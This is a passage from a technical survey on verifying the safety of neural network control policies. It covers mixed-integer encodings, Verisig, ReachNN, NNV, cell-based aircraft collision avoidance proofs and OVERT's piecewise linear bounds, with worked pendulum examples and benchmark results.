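### One integer program for the whole loop

If the plant is linear, the mixed-integer encoding of the previous section extends to the loop almost unchanged. For the example above, each time step needs four constraints per ReLU and one equation for the plant. Ten copies, each starting from the state the previous one produced, form a single program with 20 zero-or-one variables. Maximizing the final state gives the exact answer, 1/1024, because the program never replaces a state with a range. The encoding needs bounds on the input of every ReLU. The growing ranges in the table can serve as these bounds, and they slow the solver down but don't change the result.

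Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues introduced a method for verifying ReLU policies in 2018. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes it as encoding the policy and its environment in one large mixed-integer program, which requires an environment that linear constraints can express. For other environments, one can train a second network to imitate the environment and encode that network too, but the proof then covers only the imitation.

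Solving time depends mainly on the number of zero-or-one variables and can grow exponentially with it. The smaller pendulum policy from the first section has 50 ReLUs, so 25 steps of that loop would need 1,250 of these variables for the policy alone.

### Turning a sigmoid network into differential equations

Many control networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and the closely related tanh rises from −1 to 1. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, exploit the fact that the slope of the sigmoid at any point is σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input z, let g(s) = σ(sz). Then

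g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = σ(z), and dg/ds = z · g · (1 − g).

A program that can solve differential equations can therefore evaluate a sigmoid. It starts at 0.5 and integrates the equation over one unit of artificial time, which gives σ(z).

This lets Verisig translate the network into a hybrid system, a model that switches between a finite number of modes and follows a set of differential equations in each. Every layer becomes a mode. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the model computes the weighted sums for the next layer, resets the clock and enters the next mode. Engineers already describe many plants as hybrid systems, so Verisig can join the plant and the translated network into one model and pass it to an existing analysis tool. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow*, which encloses the reachable states in Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining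 error, so it preserves much of the dependence on the initial state.

The method handles nonlinear plants in discrete time or in continuous time, where the plant follows a differential equation between control decisions. The translation works for sigmoid and tanh networks but not ReLU networks.

Ivanov and colleagues tested it on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the opposite one. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses a little each time it uses the engine. By convention, a policy solves the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. The researchers tried to prove that their policy, with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units, earns at least 90 points from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4 with the car at rest.

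The policy acts very differently at the two ends of this interval, so a single run over all of it would have been too imprecise. The researchers split it into 13 pieces. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them, taking between 8 and 24 minutes for each and about three hours in total. The proof failed on the last piece, from −0.6 to −0.59. When the researchers then simulated the car from −0.6, it scored 88, so the failure pointed to a real weakness in the policy.

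Their other case, a quadrotor model with six state variables, was harder. The quadrotor has to stay within 0.32 meters of a planned path for 30 steps, and its policy chooses one of eight discrete actions. When a set of states straddles the border between two actions, the analysis has to follow both, so the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers allowed the quadrotor to start anywhere in a square 10 centimeters wide, with its other state variables at zero, and had to divide this square into 16 parts. All 16 proofs succeeded, but they took seven and a half hours in total.

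The main limitation is therefore that the initial set has to be small or finely divided. Network depth is less of a problem. Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig with a mixed-integer encoding on networks of two to ten layers, without a plant. The integer program was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time rose exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's rose linearly. The journal version, *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), replaced the sigmoid with a Taylor series and a worst-case error bound to make the method scale better.

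### Replacing the network by a polynomial

A less literal way to represent the policy is to find a polynomial P that stays close to it on the current set of states, and a number ε such that

P(x) − ε ≤ π(x) ≤ P(x) + ε for every x in that set.

The analysis then replaces the network with P and adds an unknown error of up to ε. In the shrinking loop, P(x) = −x gives x(t+1) = 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.5ε. With ε = 0.01 at every step, the bound after ten steps is about ±0.011, compared with ±57.7 for separate ranges.

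Sherlock, which Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan extended to control loops in 2019, fits a piecewise polynomial to the network and bounds the error. It accepts nonlinear plants in continuous time but only ReLU networks. ReachNN requires only that the network be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed constant times the change in its input. Networks of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units satisfy this, including networks that mix them.

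ReachNN builds its polynomial from the network's values on a regular grid of points, using Bernstein's classical formula. Finding ε is the difficult part. Huang and colleagues give a general formula for ε that depends only on the size of the box, the degree of the polynomial and L, but the result is often much larger than necessary. For the shrinking loop, the degree-1 polynomial built from the policy's values at −1 and 1 matches the policy exactly, but the formula gives ε = 1.

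They therefore also bound the error by sampling. They divide the box into small cells, measure the gap between the polynomial and the network at the center of each, and add the most that the gap could grow between the center and the edge. L limits this growth, so unlike ordinary testing, the method also covers the points between the samples. In the example, 200 cells reduce ε to 0.01.

The price is the number of samples. Halving the allowance for what happens between them takes twice as many cells along each state variable, and with four variables that means 16 times as many in total. Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with Sherlock and Verisig on six nonlinear plants with two to four state variables, using four networks for each:

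| Networks | Cases | Proved by Sherlock | Proved by Verisig | Proved by ReachNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 | 6, in 3 to 139 s | not applicable | 6, in 128 to 7,842 s |
| Sigmoid or tanh | 12 | not applicable | 6, in 7 to 35 s | 6, in 244 to 1,481 s |
| Mixed | 6 | not applicable | not applicable | 4, in 108 to 10,032 s |

ReachNN was much slower wherever another tool also succeeded, but it has an advantage in the last row. Verisig and ReachNN each proved six sigmoid and tanh cases, but not the same six. ReachNN alone proved two cases with two state variables, and Verisig alone proved two with four state variables.

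The method fails when a network has a large L. For a pendulum on a cart, Huang and colleagues started with a policy whose estimated L was 874.5, and the error bound became useless by the tenth step. They then trained a new network to copy the policy while penalizing a large L. The copy had an estimated L of 14.7, behaved similarly in simulation, and allowed a much tighter analysis. The resulting bounds apply only to the copy, so anyone who relies on them has to install it in place of the original.

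### Star sets

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) kept the link between state and action by representing the reachable set as a star set. Like a zonotope, a star set describes every quantity as a linear expression in shared variables, but it can also impose linear inequalities on those variables. These inequalities allow it to represent the triangle relaxation of a ReLU or one half of a set that has been cut in two. NNV writes the plant's state and the policy's output in terms of the same variables, so adding them combines only values that can occur together under the approximation.

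For ReLU policies and linear plants in discrete time, NNV can compute the reachable sets exactly and return the complete set of starting states that lead to a violation. For nonlinear plants and for sigmoid or tanh policies, it overapproximates the reachable sets. It handles nonlinear plants with CORA, a toolbox that works with zonotopes.

Tran and colleagues tested NNV on an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The policy has five layers of 20 ReLUs and makes a decision every tenth of a second. The car is traveling at 30 to 30.5 meters per second, about 60 meters behind the lead vehicle, when the lead vehicle suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 meters plus 1.4 times the car's speed. On a linear plant, NNV proved this in 9.6 seconds when the lead vehicle starts at 29 to 30 meters per second. If the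 lead vehicle starts slower than 27 meters per second, the property is false.

They then modeled the plant in continuous time and added a small friction term. At 30 meters per second, this term contributes 0.09 to an equation in which the braking command contributes 10. NNV now found violations at every starting speed, including those it had previously proved safe. Tran and colleagues call this surprising and note that they had trained the policy on the linear model. In this mode, NNV reports "unsafe" only after a simulation has produced a real counterexample, so the violations are not artifacts of overapproximation. A safety proof for a convenient model can therefore fail to hold for a nearly identical one.

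The exact method splits sets in two and can need as much computation as ExactReach. The approximate method avoids the splits but proves less. For the aircraft networks' property about an intruder straight ahead, exact star sets proved 42 cases in 1,371 seconds, approximate star sets proved 29 in 52 seconds, and zonotopes proved only 2. Nonlinear plants also take longer to analyze. The cruise control analysis took 9.6 seconds with the linear plant, but more than five minutes when friction made the plant nonlinear. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV3, the current version, still uses star sets.

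### Collision avoidance, cell by cell

Julian and Kochenderfer instead used sets so small that ignoring the link between state and control input adds little error. In the shrinking loop, suppose the verifier divides [−1, 1] into cells of width 0.1 and bounds the state and control input separately in each. For the cell [0.9, 1.0], it computes a range of next states of [0.4, 0.55], while the true range is [0.45, 0.5]. The computed set now shrinks at each step until it covers only a few cells around zero.

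Their algorithm works with any network verifier:

1. Divide the state space into boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell, use the verifier to find every action that the policy could choose somewhere in the cell.
3. Mark the cells in which the system can start.
4. For each marked cell and each of its possible actions, bound the next state using the plant's equations, and mark every cell that overlaps the result for the next time step.
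5. Repeat the fourth step until a marked cell is unsafe or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no unsafe cell, the system is proved safe for all future time, not just up to a fixed horizon, because further steps would produce the same set.

On mountain car, with a policy that can only push left, push right or coast, the algorithm proved that the car reaches the goal from every position and velocity in the state space. The proof used 341,523 cells. ReluVal, a verifier based on interval bounds and splitting, found the possible actions in 73 seconds, while Reluplex needed 16 hours. Julian and Kochenderfer also tried sampling 100 random points per cell, which took longer than ReluVal and missed an action in one cell.

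Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) then applied the method to aircraft in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They built two open-source systems modeled loosely on early versions of the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS issues advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues advisories to turn. Both use small ReLU networks to approximate a lookup table, and the networks give the same advisory as the table about 95 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. The proofs are about the networks themselves, so they also cover the states where network and table disagree.

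For VerticalCAS, a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are separated by less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The state consists of the altitude difference, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, which counts down from 40 seconds. With 653,600 cells and nine networks, the analysis needed 52.5 million queries to ReluVal, which took 5.5 hours of processor time.

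The proof depends on how the two aircraft may move. The intruder flies level throughout. The pilot obeys each advisory at once, with an acceleration close to a fixed value, for example 12.2 feet per second squared for an ordinary climb, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate by up to 3 in either direction. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened all these ranges by an amount δ to find out how much freedom the proof tolerates:

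| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

At δ = 5, the ranges include every acceleration that the designers assumed for a climb or descent advisory. The range after "clear of conflict" is 8, still narrower than the 10.7 in the design. The failure at δ = 6 may be due to the overapproximation, so it does not show that a collision can happen.

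A slow pilot is a more serious problem. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to follow any advisory from the previous three seconds, near mid-air collisions became reachable. Suppose the aircraft is just below the intruder and the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs and ends up above the intruder. The system then switches its advice to "climb" just as the pilot begins to follow the earlier advice to descend, and the cycle repeats. Adding a rule that forbids a second reversal restored the proof, which then covers the networks together with the rule.

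HorizontalCAS was harder to verify because turning makes the plant nonlinear. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the two aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only under very strict assumptions: the pilot's aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the intruder never turns, and the pilot turns at exactly the advised rate. Allowing the turn rates to vary slightly broke the proof. Retraining the networks to issue alerts more readily made the proof hold with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but it also made alerts more frequent.

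The method also could not prove safety after either of two other changes. The first was to have both aircraft fly at the same speed. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that no such proof is possible in general if the intruder can maneuver as well as the aircraft it is chasing. The second was to allow for position errors of 5 percent, which made the queries take about a hundred times longer. Many cells then permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out endless switching between the two.

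These proofs are consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran later found in the ACAS Xu prototype, because the networks are different and HorizontalCAS was verified at only one pair of speeds. The proofs show that a network policy in a realistic task can be safe from every starting state in a large region, provided that people and aircraft behave as assumed.

The assumptions arguably have to be so strict only because the method considers the worst case. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe if some sequence of accelerations leads to a collision, however unlikely that sequence is. A probability of collision would be more informative in such cases, but calculating it accurately requires an accurate model of how likely each maneuver is.

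The other objection is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Both aircraft systems have only three continuous state variables. At twenty cells per variable, three variables give 8,000 cells and six give 64 million, before any refinement near the unsafe region. Sidrane and colleagues object to both NNV and the cell method because computing an explicit set at every step compounds the error, and splitting the initial set to compensate scales poorly with the number of state variables. Their algorithm, OVERT, instead keeps a symbolic description of the loop across several steps.

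## How OVERT verifies a nonlinear control loop

A mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU policy exactly, and copies of that program can represent a whole control loop, but only if the plant is also linear or piecewise linear. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which is neither, so OVERT encloses the sine between two piecewise linear functions. The same kind of constraint can then describe both the plant and the policy, so one solver can handle both.

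Sidrane and colleagues presented an early version of OVERT in 2019 at the Safe Machine Learning workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations. They described it as able to use any network verification tool, so users could pick one that suited their problem. For the journal version, they first tried Reluplex, then switched to mixed-integer programming because it was faster.

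OVERT rewrites the equations of a discrete-time plant as a list of simpler ones. It then puts piecewise linear bounds around every nonlinear function on the list. Finally, it makes one copy of the result for each time step, adds the policy, and passes everything to the solver.

### Rewriting the plant

Sidrane and colleagues illustrate the rewriting with the function

f(x, y, z) = sin(x² + y − log z),

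where x, y and z each lie between 1 and 2. Good piecewise linear bounds are hard to find for a function of three variables but fairly easy to find for a function of one. OVERT therefore introduces a new variable for each operation:

| New variable | Definition | Range | Form after the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x² | 1 to 4 | Upper and lower bound |
| v₂ | v₁ + y | 2 to 6 | Unchanged |
| v₃ | log z | 0 to 0.69 | Upper and lower bound |
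| v₄ | v₂ − v₃ | 1.31 to 6 | Unchanged |
| v₅ | sin v₄ | −1 to 1 | Upper and lower bound |

The sums are already linear, so OVERT keeps them as exact equations. That leaves three nonlinear functions, each of a single variable. For the first of them, OVERT finds a piecewise linear function U that lies above x² and another, L, that lies below it. It then replaces the equation v₁ = x² with two inequalities:

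v₁ ≤ U(x)

v₁ ≥ L(x)

These inequalities allow v₁ to take any value between L(x) and U(x), including the true one. Sidrane and colleagues call the result a relational overapproximation because it relates x to a set of possible values instead of a single one.

Errors carry over to later lines of the table. If v₁ is 0.01 too large, v₄ is also 0.01 too large. The sine's slope is never steeper than 1, so this changes v₅ by at most 0.01, on top of the error from the sine's own bounds. An exponential can magnify such an error.

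### Turning products into sums

Many plants multiply one variable by another. The car in the OVERT benchmarks, for example, moves forward at a rate equal to its speed times the cosine of its heading. A product of two variables is not linear, and it is not a function of one variable either. OVERT converts it using the identity

p · q = exp(log p + log q),

which contains only a sum and three functions of one variable.

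The identity requires p and q to be positive, but the cosine of a heading can be negative. OVERT therefore shifts and rescales each factor so that it lies between ξ and 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive number. A software example on Julia Packages, a directory of programs in the Julia language, uses ξ = 0.1. With this value, a speed p between 1 and 2 and a cosine q between −1 and 1 become

p′ = p − 0.9

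q′ = q/2 + 0.6

Both new variables lie between 0.1 and 1.1. Substituting them into the product gives

p · q = 2p′q′ − 1.2p′ + 1.8q′ − 1.08.

Only the first term is nonlinear, and OVERT replaces p′q′ with exp(log p′ + log q′). A single multiplication therefore requires bounds on two logarithms and an exponential. OVERT handles division the same way, but subtracts the logarithms.

### Bounding a curve with straight lines

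OVERT next finds the points where a function switches between convex and concave, and treats the regions between them separately. A convex function, such as x², curves upwards. A secant, which is a line through two points on the graph, lies above the graph between those points, and a tangent lies below the graph. OVERT therefore uses secants for the upper bound and tangents for the lower bound. For a concave function, which curves downwards, it does the reverse. In the example above, sin v₄ is concave from 1.31 to π and convex from π to 6.

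One secant is usually too coarse. On the interval from −1 to 2, the secant of x² runs from (−1, 1) to (2, 4), and the area between it and the curve is 4.5. Two secants that meet at a point p on the curve fit it more closely, and OVERT looks for the p that minimizes the area between them and the curve.

The area under the secants is a sum of trapezoids, and moving one breakpoint xᵢ changes only the two trapezoids that meet there. The derivative of the area with respect to xᵢ is

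½ · [f′(xᵢ)(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁) − (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁))].

Setting this to zero gives the optimality condition

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

The slope of the curve at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the line joining the two neighboring breakpoints. For x² with one breakpoint, the neighbors are the ends of the interval. The line between them has slope (4 − 1)/3 = 1, and the curve has slope 2p at the breakpoint p, so p = 0.5. The two secants are −0.5x + 0.5 and 2.5x − 1, and the area falls from 4.5 to 1.125.

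With n secants, the area for x² is 4.5/n², so three secants would reduce it to 0.5. The breakpoints are evenly spaced because x² has the same curvature everywhere. For the sine between 0 and π/2, two secants meet at 0.881 instead of the midpoint, 0.785, because the sine bends more near its peak.

Tangents need a separate calculation. Sidrane and colleagues prove that the best single tangent over an interval touches the curve at the midpoint. The area under a line is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best tangent below a convex curve is the one that is highest there. It cannot be higher than the curve, and it reaches the curve's height only by touching the curve at the midpoint. With several tangents, the optimality condition places each breakpoint where two neighboring tangents cross.

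OVERT makes an exception at the ends of each region, where it forces the outermost tangents to touch the curve so that the bounds don't jump where a convex region meets a concave one. This constraint can make the bounds considerably looser. For x² on [−1, 2], two tangents fixed at the ends leave an area of 2.25 between them and the curve, whereas two freely placed tangents would leave 0.5625. Adding a third tangent at the midpoint to the fixed pair also reduces the area to 0.5625.

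### How optimal the bounds are

A derivative of zero can indicate a minimum, a maximum or neither. For secants with a single breakpoint p, the second derivative of the area is ½f″(p) times the width of the interval. This is positive when f″ is positive, so the point is a minimum. For the general case, Sidrane and colleagues state that they do not prove that the point they derive is a minimum, but that it appears to be one empirically. They describe the corresponding question for tangents as open. According to the software's page on Julia Packages, OVERT is guaranteed to identify the tightest piecewise linear bounds, but the article contains no proof of this guarantee.

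OVERT's bounds are sound even if its breakpoints are slightly wrong, which can happen because it finds them with a numerical equation solver. If the solver returned 0.4 instead of 0.5 for x², the area between the secants and the curve would be 1.14 instead of 1.125, but both secants would still lie above the curve. Misplaced tangents are also valid bounds, but they may no longer meet at the breakpoints. OVERT closes such a gap by using the higher of the two values for an upper bound and the lower one for a lower bound.

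Using more segments tightens the bounds but makes the solver's problem larger. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the largest relative error below 2 percent.

### From bounds to solver constraints

A piecewise linear bound normally comes with a list of conditions, such as "use the first line if x is below 0.5". OVERT writes it as a single formula instead. Each breakpoint gets a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at that breakpoint and 0 at all the others. For the two secants of x², these functions are

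β₀(x) = max(0, (0.5 − x)/1.5)

β₁(x) = max(0, min((x + 1)/1.5, (2 − x)/1.5))

β₂(x) = max(0, (x − 0.5)/1.5)

The upper bound is their sum, weighted by the height of the curve at each breakpoint:

U(x) = 1 · β₀(x) + 0.25 · β₁(x) + 4 · β₂(x).

At x = 1 the three functions equal 0, 2/3 and 1/3, so U(1) = 1.5. The true value of x² there is 1.

This form is convenient because max(0, ·) is a ReLU and min(p, q) equals p − max(0, p − q). The bounds on the plant therefore use the same operation as the policy, so both can be encoded with one zero-or-one variable per ReLU. SISL, the Stanford laboratory that publishes the code, says the verification package uses the free solver GLPK by default, but the commercial solver Gurobi tends to perform better.

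The encoding requires a lower and an upper bound on the input of every ReLU. For the plant, OVERT already has these bounds from the previous stage. For the policy, it computes them with MaxSens, one of the incomplete reachability methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes MaxSens as tighter than the interval arithmetic used in the original version of this encoding.

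In principle, OVERT can also verify policies with smooth activation functions such as tanh, by bounding each unit the way it bounds the sine in the plant. Sidrane and colleagues expect this to scale less well than verifying ReLU policies, which need no approximation.

### The pendulum through one step

The pendulum starts with an angle between 1 and 1.2 radians and a velocity between 0 and 0.2. Its only nonlinear function is the sine of the angle, which is concave over this range. Two secants therefore bound it from below, and two tangents bound it from above. OVERT then moves each bound outwards by a small amount ε to allow for rounding errors. With ε = 0.01, the value in the article's printed pendulum bounds, the result is:

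| Angle | Lower bound | True sine | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.851 |
| 1.101 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.906 |
| 1.2 | 0.922 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

Let s be the variable that replaces the sine, and let x₁′ and x₂′ be the angle and velocity after one step. The illustrative policy from the first section, u = −0.4 − x₂, can again stand in for the network. The complete problem is then

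1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.2

0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.2

L(x₁) ≤ s ≤ U(x₁)

u = −0.4 − x₂

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.1x₂

x₂′ = x₂ + 0.2s + 0.8u

With a real network, the constraints for its ReLUs and weighted sums would replace the fourth line.

OVERT uses the solver to find the smallest and largest values of x₁′ and x₂′ that satisfy all the constraints, which takes four optimization problems. The angle x₁′ ranges from 1 to 1.22. The velocity x₂′ is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with s = 0.831, and largest at x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 0.2 with s = 0.942.

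| Method | Velocity after one step |
|---|---|
| True range | −0.152 to −0.094 |
| OVERT's constraints | −0.154 to −0.092 |
| Separate bounds on each term | −0.312 to 0.067 |

OVERT's range is entirely negative, which proves that the rod is swinging back towards the vertical. The fourth constraint relates u to x₂, so the solver cannot combine the fastest fall with the weakest torque.

The remaining error of 0.002 at each end comes entirely from ε. The secants and tangents meet the sine at 1 and 1.2, where the extreme velocities occur, so adding segments would not tighten this range.

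### Continuing over many steps

Sidrane and colleagues distinguish two ways to continue. The concrete approach stores the result as a box, with the angle between 1 and 1.22 and the velocity between −0.154 and −0.092, and uses it as the starting set of a new one-step problem. Replacing the constraints with an explicit shape like this is called concretization. Each problem stays small, but the wrapping effect makes the boxes looser with each step.

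The symbolic approach keeps the constraints. To find the reachable set after two steps, it combines the constraints for both steps, with separate variables for each, and starts the second step from x₁′ and x₂′. Only the initial states must lie in a box. The solver then optimizes the angle and velocity after the second step, subject to the constraints of both steps.

For the rotating plant from the previous section, which turns a square by 45 degrees at each step, two concrete steps enlarge the box from 1 unit to 2. A symbolic calculation over two steps amounts to a 90-degree rotation, which maps the square onto itself, so the box stays at 1 unit. After ten steps, the box would still extend 1 unit if the verifier concretized only at every second step, compared with 32 units if it concretized at every step.

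OVERT's concrete steps are enough to avoid the failure on the shrinking loop, because each one-step problem includes the policy's constraints. A single concrete step on that loop gives the exact range of ±0.5. The symbolic approach also preserves the links between state variables from one step to the next, which is necessary for the rotating plant.

This precision is costly because every additional step adds another copy of the plant and the policy, and with it more zero-or-one variables.

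OVERT therefore combines the two approaches in what Sidrane and colleagues call hybrid-symbolic reachability. The user supplies a list of intervals. The list [5, 10, 5], for instance, makes OVERT calculate symbolic sets at steps 5, 15 and 20, each starting from the previous one. The calculation up to step 5 works as follows:

1. OVERT bounds the plant over the initial box and computes a concrete box for step 1.
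2. It bounds the plant over that box, computes the next one, and continues in this way up to step 4.
3. It bounds the plant over the box for step 4, then joins the bounds from all five steps into a single symbolic problem that starts from the initial box.
4. The solution gives a tighter box for step 5, from which the next interval starts.

OVERT needs the intermediate boxes even though the symbolic problem does not start from them. It can bound the sine only over a known range of angles, and the boxes supply that range. Looser boxes give wider ranges, and the gap between a curve and a single secant grows roughly with the square of the range's width. A range ten times wider therefore makes the gap about a hundred times larger unless OVERT adds segments. Each symbolic calculation limits this error by giving the next interval a tighter box to start from.

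The algorithm does not choose the intervals. Sidrane and colleagues recommend concretizing only when the symbolic problem would otherwise become too large to solve. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, describe the original choice of intervals as hand-tuned and ad hoc. They also note that a shorter symbolic calculation can give a tighter result than a longer one if it starts from a tighter set.

Computing each reachable set requires solving two optimization problems per state variable, so the number of problems grows only linearly with the number of state variables, unlike the number of cells in Julian and Kochenderfer's method. Each problem can still take exponential time in the worst case.

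### Asking directly whether an unsafe state is feasible

OVERT can check whether the loop is safe without computing the reachable sets. It adds the unsafe condition to the constraints, and the solver either finds a solution or shows that none exists, with no objective to minimize. For the pendulum at step 10, the problem would contain the initial box, ten copies of the plant and policy, and the condition that the angle after the tenth step is below −0.2167 radians.

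To cover the whole time limit, OVERT repeats this check for each step from 1 to 25 and stops if the solver finds a solution. Each check starts from the initial box, so the last one contains 25 copies of the loop. OVERT still calculates a concrete box at every step to set the range over which it bounds the sine, but it keeps the constraints from earlier steps. For longer time limits, Sidrane and colleagues describe a variant that occasionally restarts from a symbolic reachable set.

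A feasibility problem can prove properties that a box cannot. After one step of the rotating plant, the reachable set is a diamond in which the sum of the two state variables is at most 1.41. Suppose a state is unsafe if this sum is more than 2. The box around the diamond has a corner where the sum is 2.83, so the box overlaps the unsafe set and the result is inconclusive. The feasibility problem constrains the state to the diamond itself, so it has no solution, which proves safety.

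The requirement for adaptive cruise control has a similar form, because the safe distance depends on the car's speed. Separate ranges for the two cars' positions and the speed might combine the smallest gap with the highest speed, even if that gap and speed never occur together.

The advantage disappears when the unsafe condition involves only one variable and both methods use the same symbolic problem. For the pendulum, minimizing the angle after ten symbolic steps also determines whether the angle can fall below −0.2167. The feasibility method may still do better over 25 steps because, unlike the hybrid method, it doesn't restart from boxes.

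Reachable sets show how the loop evolves. The user can also check them against another unsafe set with little extra work, but has to solve a feasibility problem again for every new property.

### Why only one of the two answers is a proof

If the solver finds the problem infeasible, the loop is safe at that step. Any real trajectory that ended in an unsafe state would be a solution, because the true sine always lies between its bounds and the policy's constraints are exact.

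The solver may report a violation even when the property holds, because it can choose a value of s that is not the sine of the angle. Suppose the pendulum's velocity after one step must not exceed −0.093. The true maximum is −0.0936, so the property holds. But OVERT's constraints allow an angle of 1.2 and a velocity of 0.2 together with s = 0.942, which gives a next velocity of −0.0916, so the solver would report a violation.

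Simulating the original pendulum from the same state shows that the counterexample is spurious, since the sine of 1.2 is 0.932 and the velocity after one step is −0.0936. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers OVERT's maximum to −0.0934, which proves the property. In other cases, adding segments, concretizing less often or splitting the initial set might help.

Sidrane and colleagues recommend starting such a simulation from the solver's counterexample. They expect the solver's trajectory to differ very little from the real one because the bounds are so tight. This is reasonable over a few steps, but small differences can grow over a long trajectory, so the simulation is still necessary.

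### Protection against rounding errors

The argument for safety assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers. If rounding pushed an upper bound slightly below the sine, the constraints could exclude a real trajectory, and an "infeasible" result would no longer prove safety. OVERT therefore moves every bound outwards by ε, which Sidrane and colleagues write "helps ensure" that rounding does not invalidate the bounds. They do not calculate how large ε has to be, although 0.01 is much larger than ordinary rounding errors.

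The solver can also stop before it finds the exact optimum. Suppose it is looking for the pendulum's smallest velocity after one step. When it stops, its best solution has a velocity of −0.150, and it has proved that no solution lies below −0.155. The true minimum is −0.154. If OVERT used −0.150 as the edge of the reachable set, it would leave out some reachable states.

OVERT instead uses the proved limit, −0.155, called the dual bound. This bound is never above the true minimum in a minimization or below the true maximum in a maximization, so the box may be slightly too large but still contains every reachable state. Sidrane and colleagues report that the difference is small in practice. In *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*, Sidrane points out that the dual bound is essential when the user sets a time limit, because the best solution found by then may be far from the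 optimum.

The dual bound protects only the reachable set calculation. A feasibility problem has nothing to minimize or maximize, so the user has to rely on the ε gap and on the solver being right when it reports that no solution exists.

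## What OVERT's experiments showed

Sidrane and colleagues tested OVERT on nine problems built from four plants. OVERT proved the required property in six and refuted it in the other three, all of which involve a car that has to reach a goal.

### Four plants and nine policies

The first plant is the pendulum from the earlier sections. It has two policies, the one with two layers of 25 ReLUs and a larger one with two layers of 50.

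The second plant is called TORA, short for translational oscillations by a rotational actuator. A spring connects a cart to a wall, and a motor inside the cart swings a weight on an arm. The policy has to use the swinging weight to bring the cart to rest. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the equations are

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.1x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + 0.1 · (0.1 sin x₃(t) − x₁(t))

x₃(t+1) = x₃(t) + 0.1x₄(t)

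x₄(t+1) = x₄(t) + 0.1u(t)

Roughly, x₁ and x₂ describe the cart's motion, and x₃ and x₄ the weight's.

The car's state is its two position coordinates, heading and speed, and its policy sets the acceleration and the rate of turn. In the adaptive cruise control problem, the state is the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. The lead car brakes, and the policy controls the acceleration of the car behind it.

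| Problems | State variables | Hidden layers | Initial set | Steps | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (S1, S2) | 2 | Two of 25 or 50 | Angle 1 to 1.2, velocity 0 to 0.2 | 25 (2.5 s) | Angle never below −0.2167 |
| TORA (T1, T2, T3) | 4 | Three of 25, 50 or 100 | x₁ 0.6 to 0.7, x₂ −0.7 to −0.6, x₃ −0.4 to −0.3, x₄ 0.5 to 0.6 | 15 (1.5 s) | x₁ stays between −2 and 2 |
| Car (C1, C2, C3) | 4 | One of 100, 200 or 300 | Position 9.5 to 9.55 and −4.5 to −4.45, heading 2.1 to 2.11, speed 1.5 to 1.51 | 10 (2 s) | Position enters a 1.2 by 0.4 box around the origin |
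| Cruise control (ACC) | 6 | One of 3, three of 20 | Lead car at 90 to 91 m, rear car at 10 to 11 m, both at 30 to 30.2 m/s, accelerations 0 to 0.01 | 55 (5.5 s) | Gap at least 10 m plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed |

*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) had already defined versions of all four problems to compare closed-loop tools. Its definitions help clear up some slips in the OVERT article. The article lists the initial ranges for cruise control in a different order from its list of variables, and the table above uses the order that matches the earlier definition. The article also describes the 300-unit car network as the original from the work on Sherlock, while Johnson and colleagues give that network 500 units. Finally, it gives the pendulum's limit as about −15 degrees, but −0.2167 radians is −12.4 degrees.

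The guarantee for S1 is that if a model pendulum under the smaller policy starts 57 to 69 degrees to the right of vertical, while falling at no more than 0.2 radians per second, it will not lean more than 12.4 degrees to the left at any of the next 25 steps. The initial set covers about 3 percent of the possible angles.

### How much the properties demand of a policy

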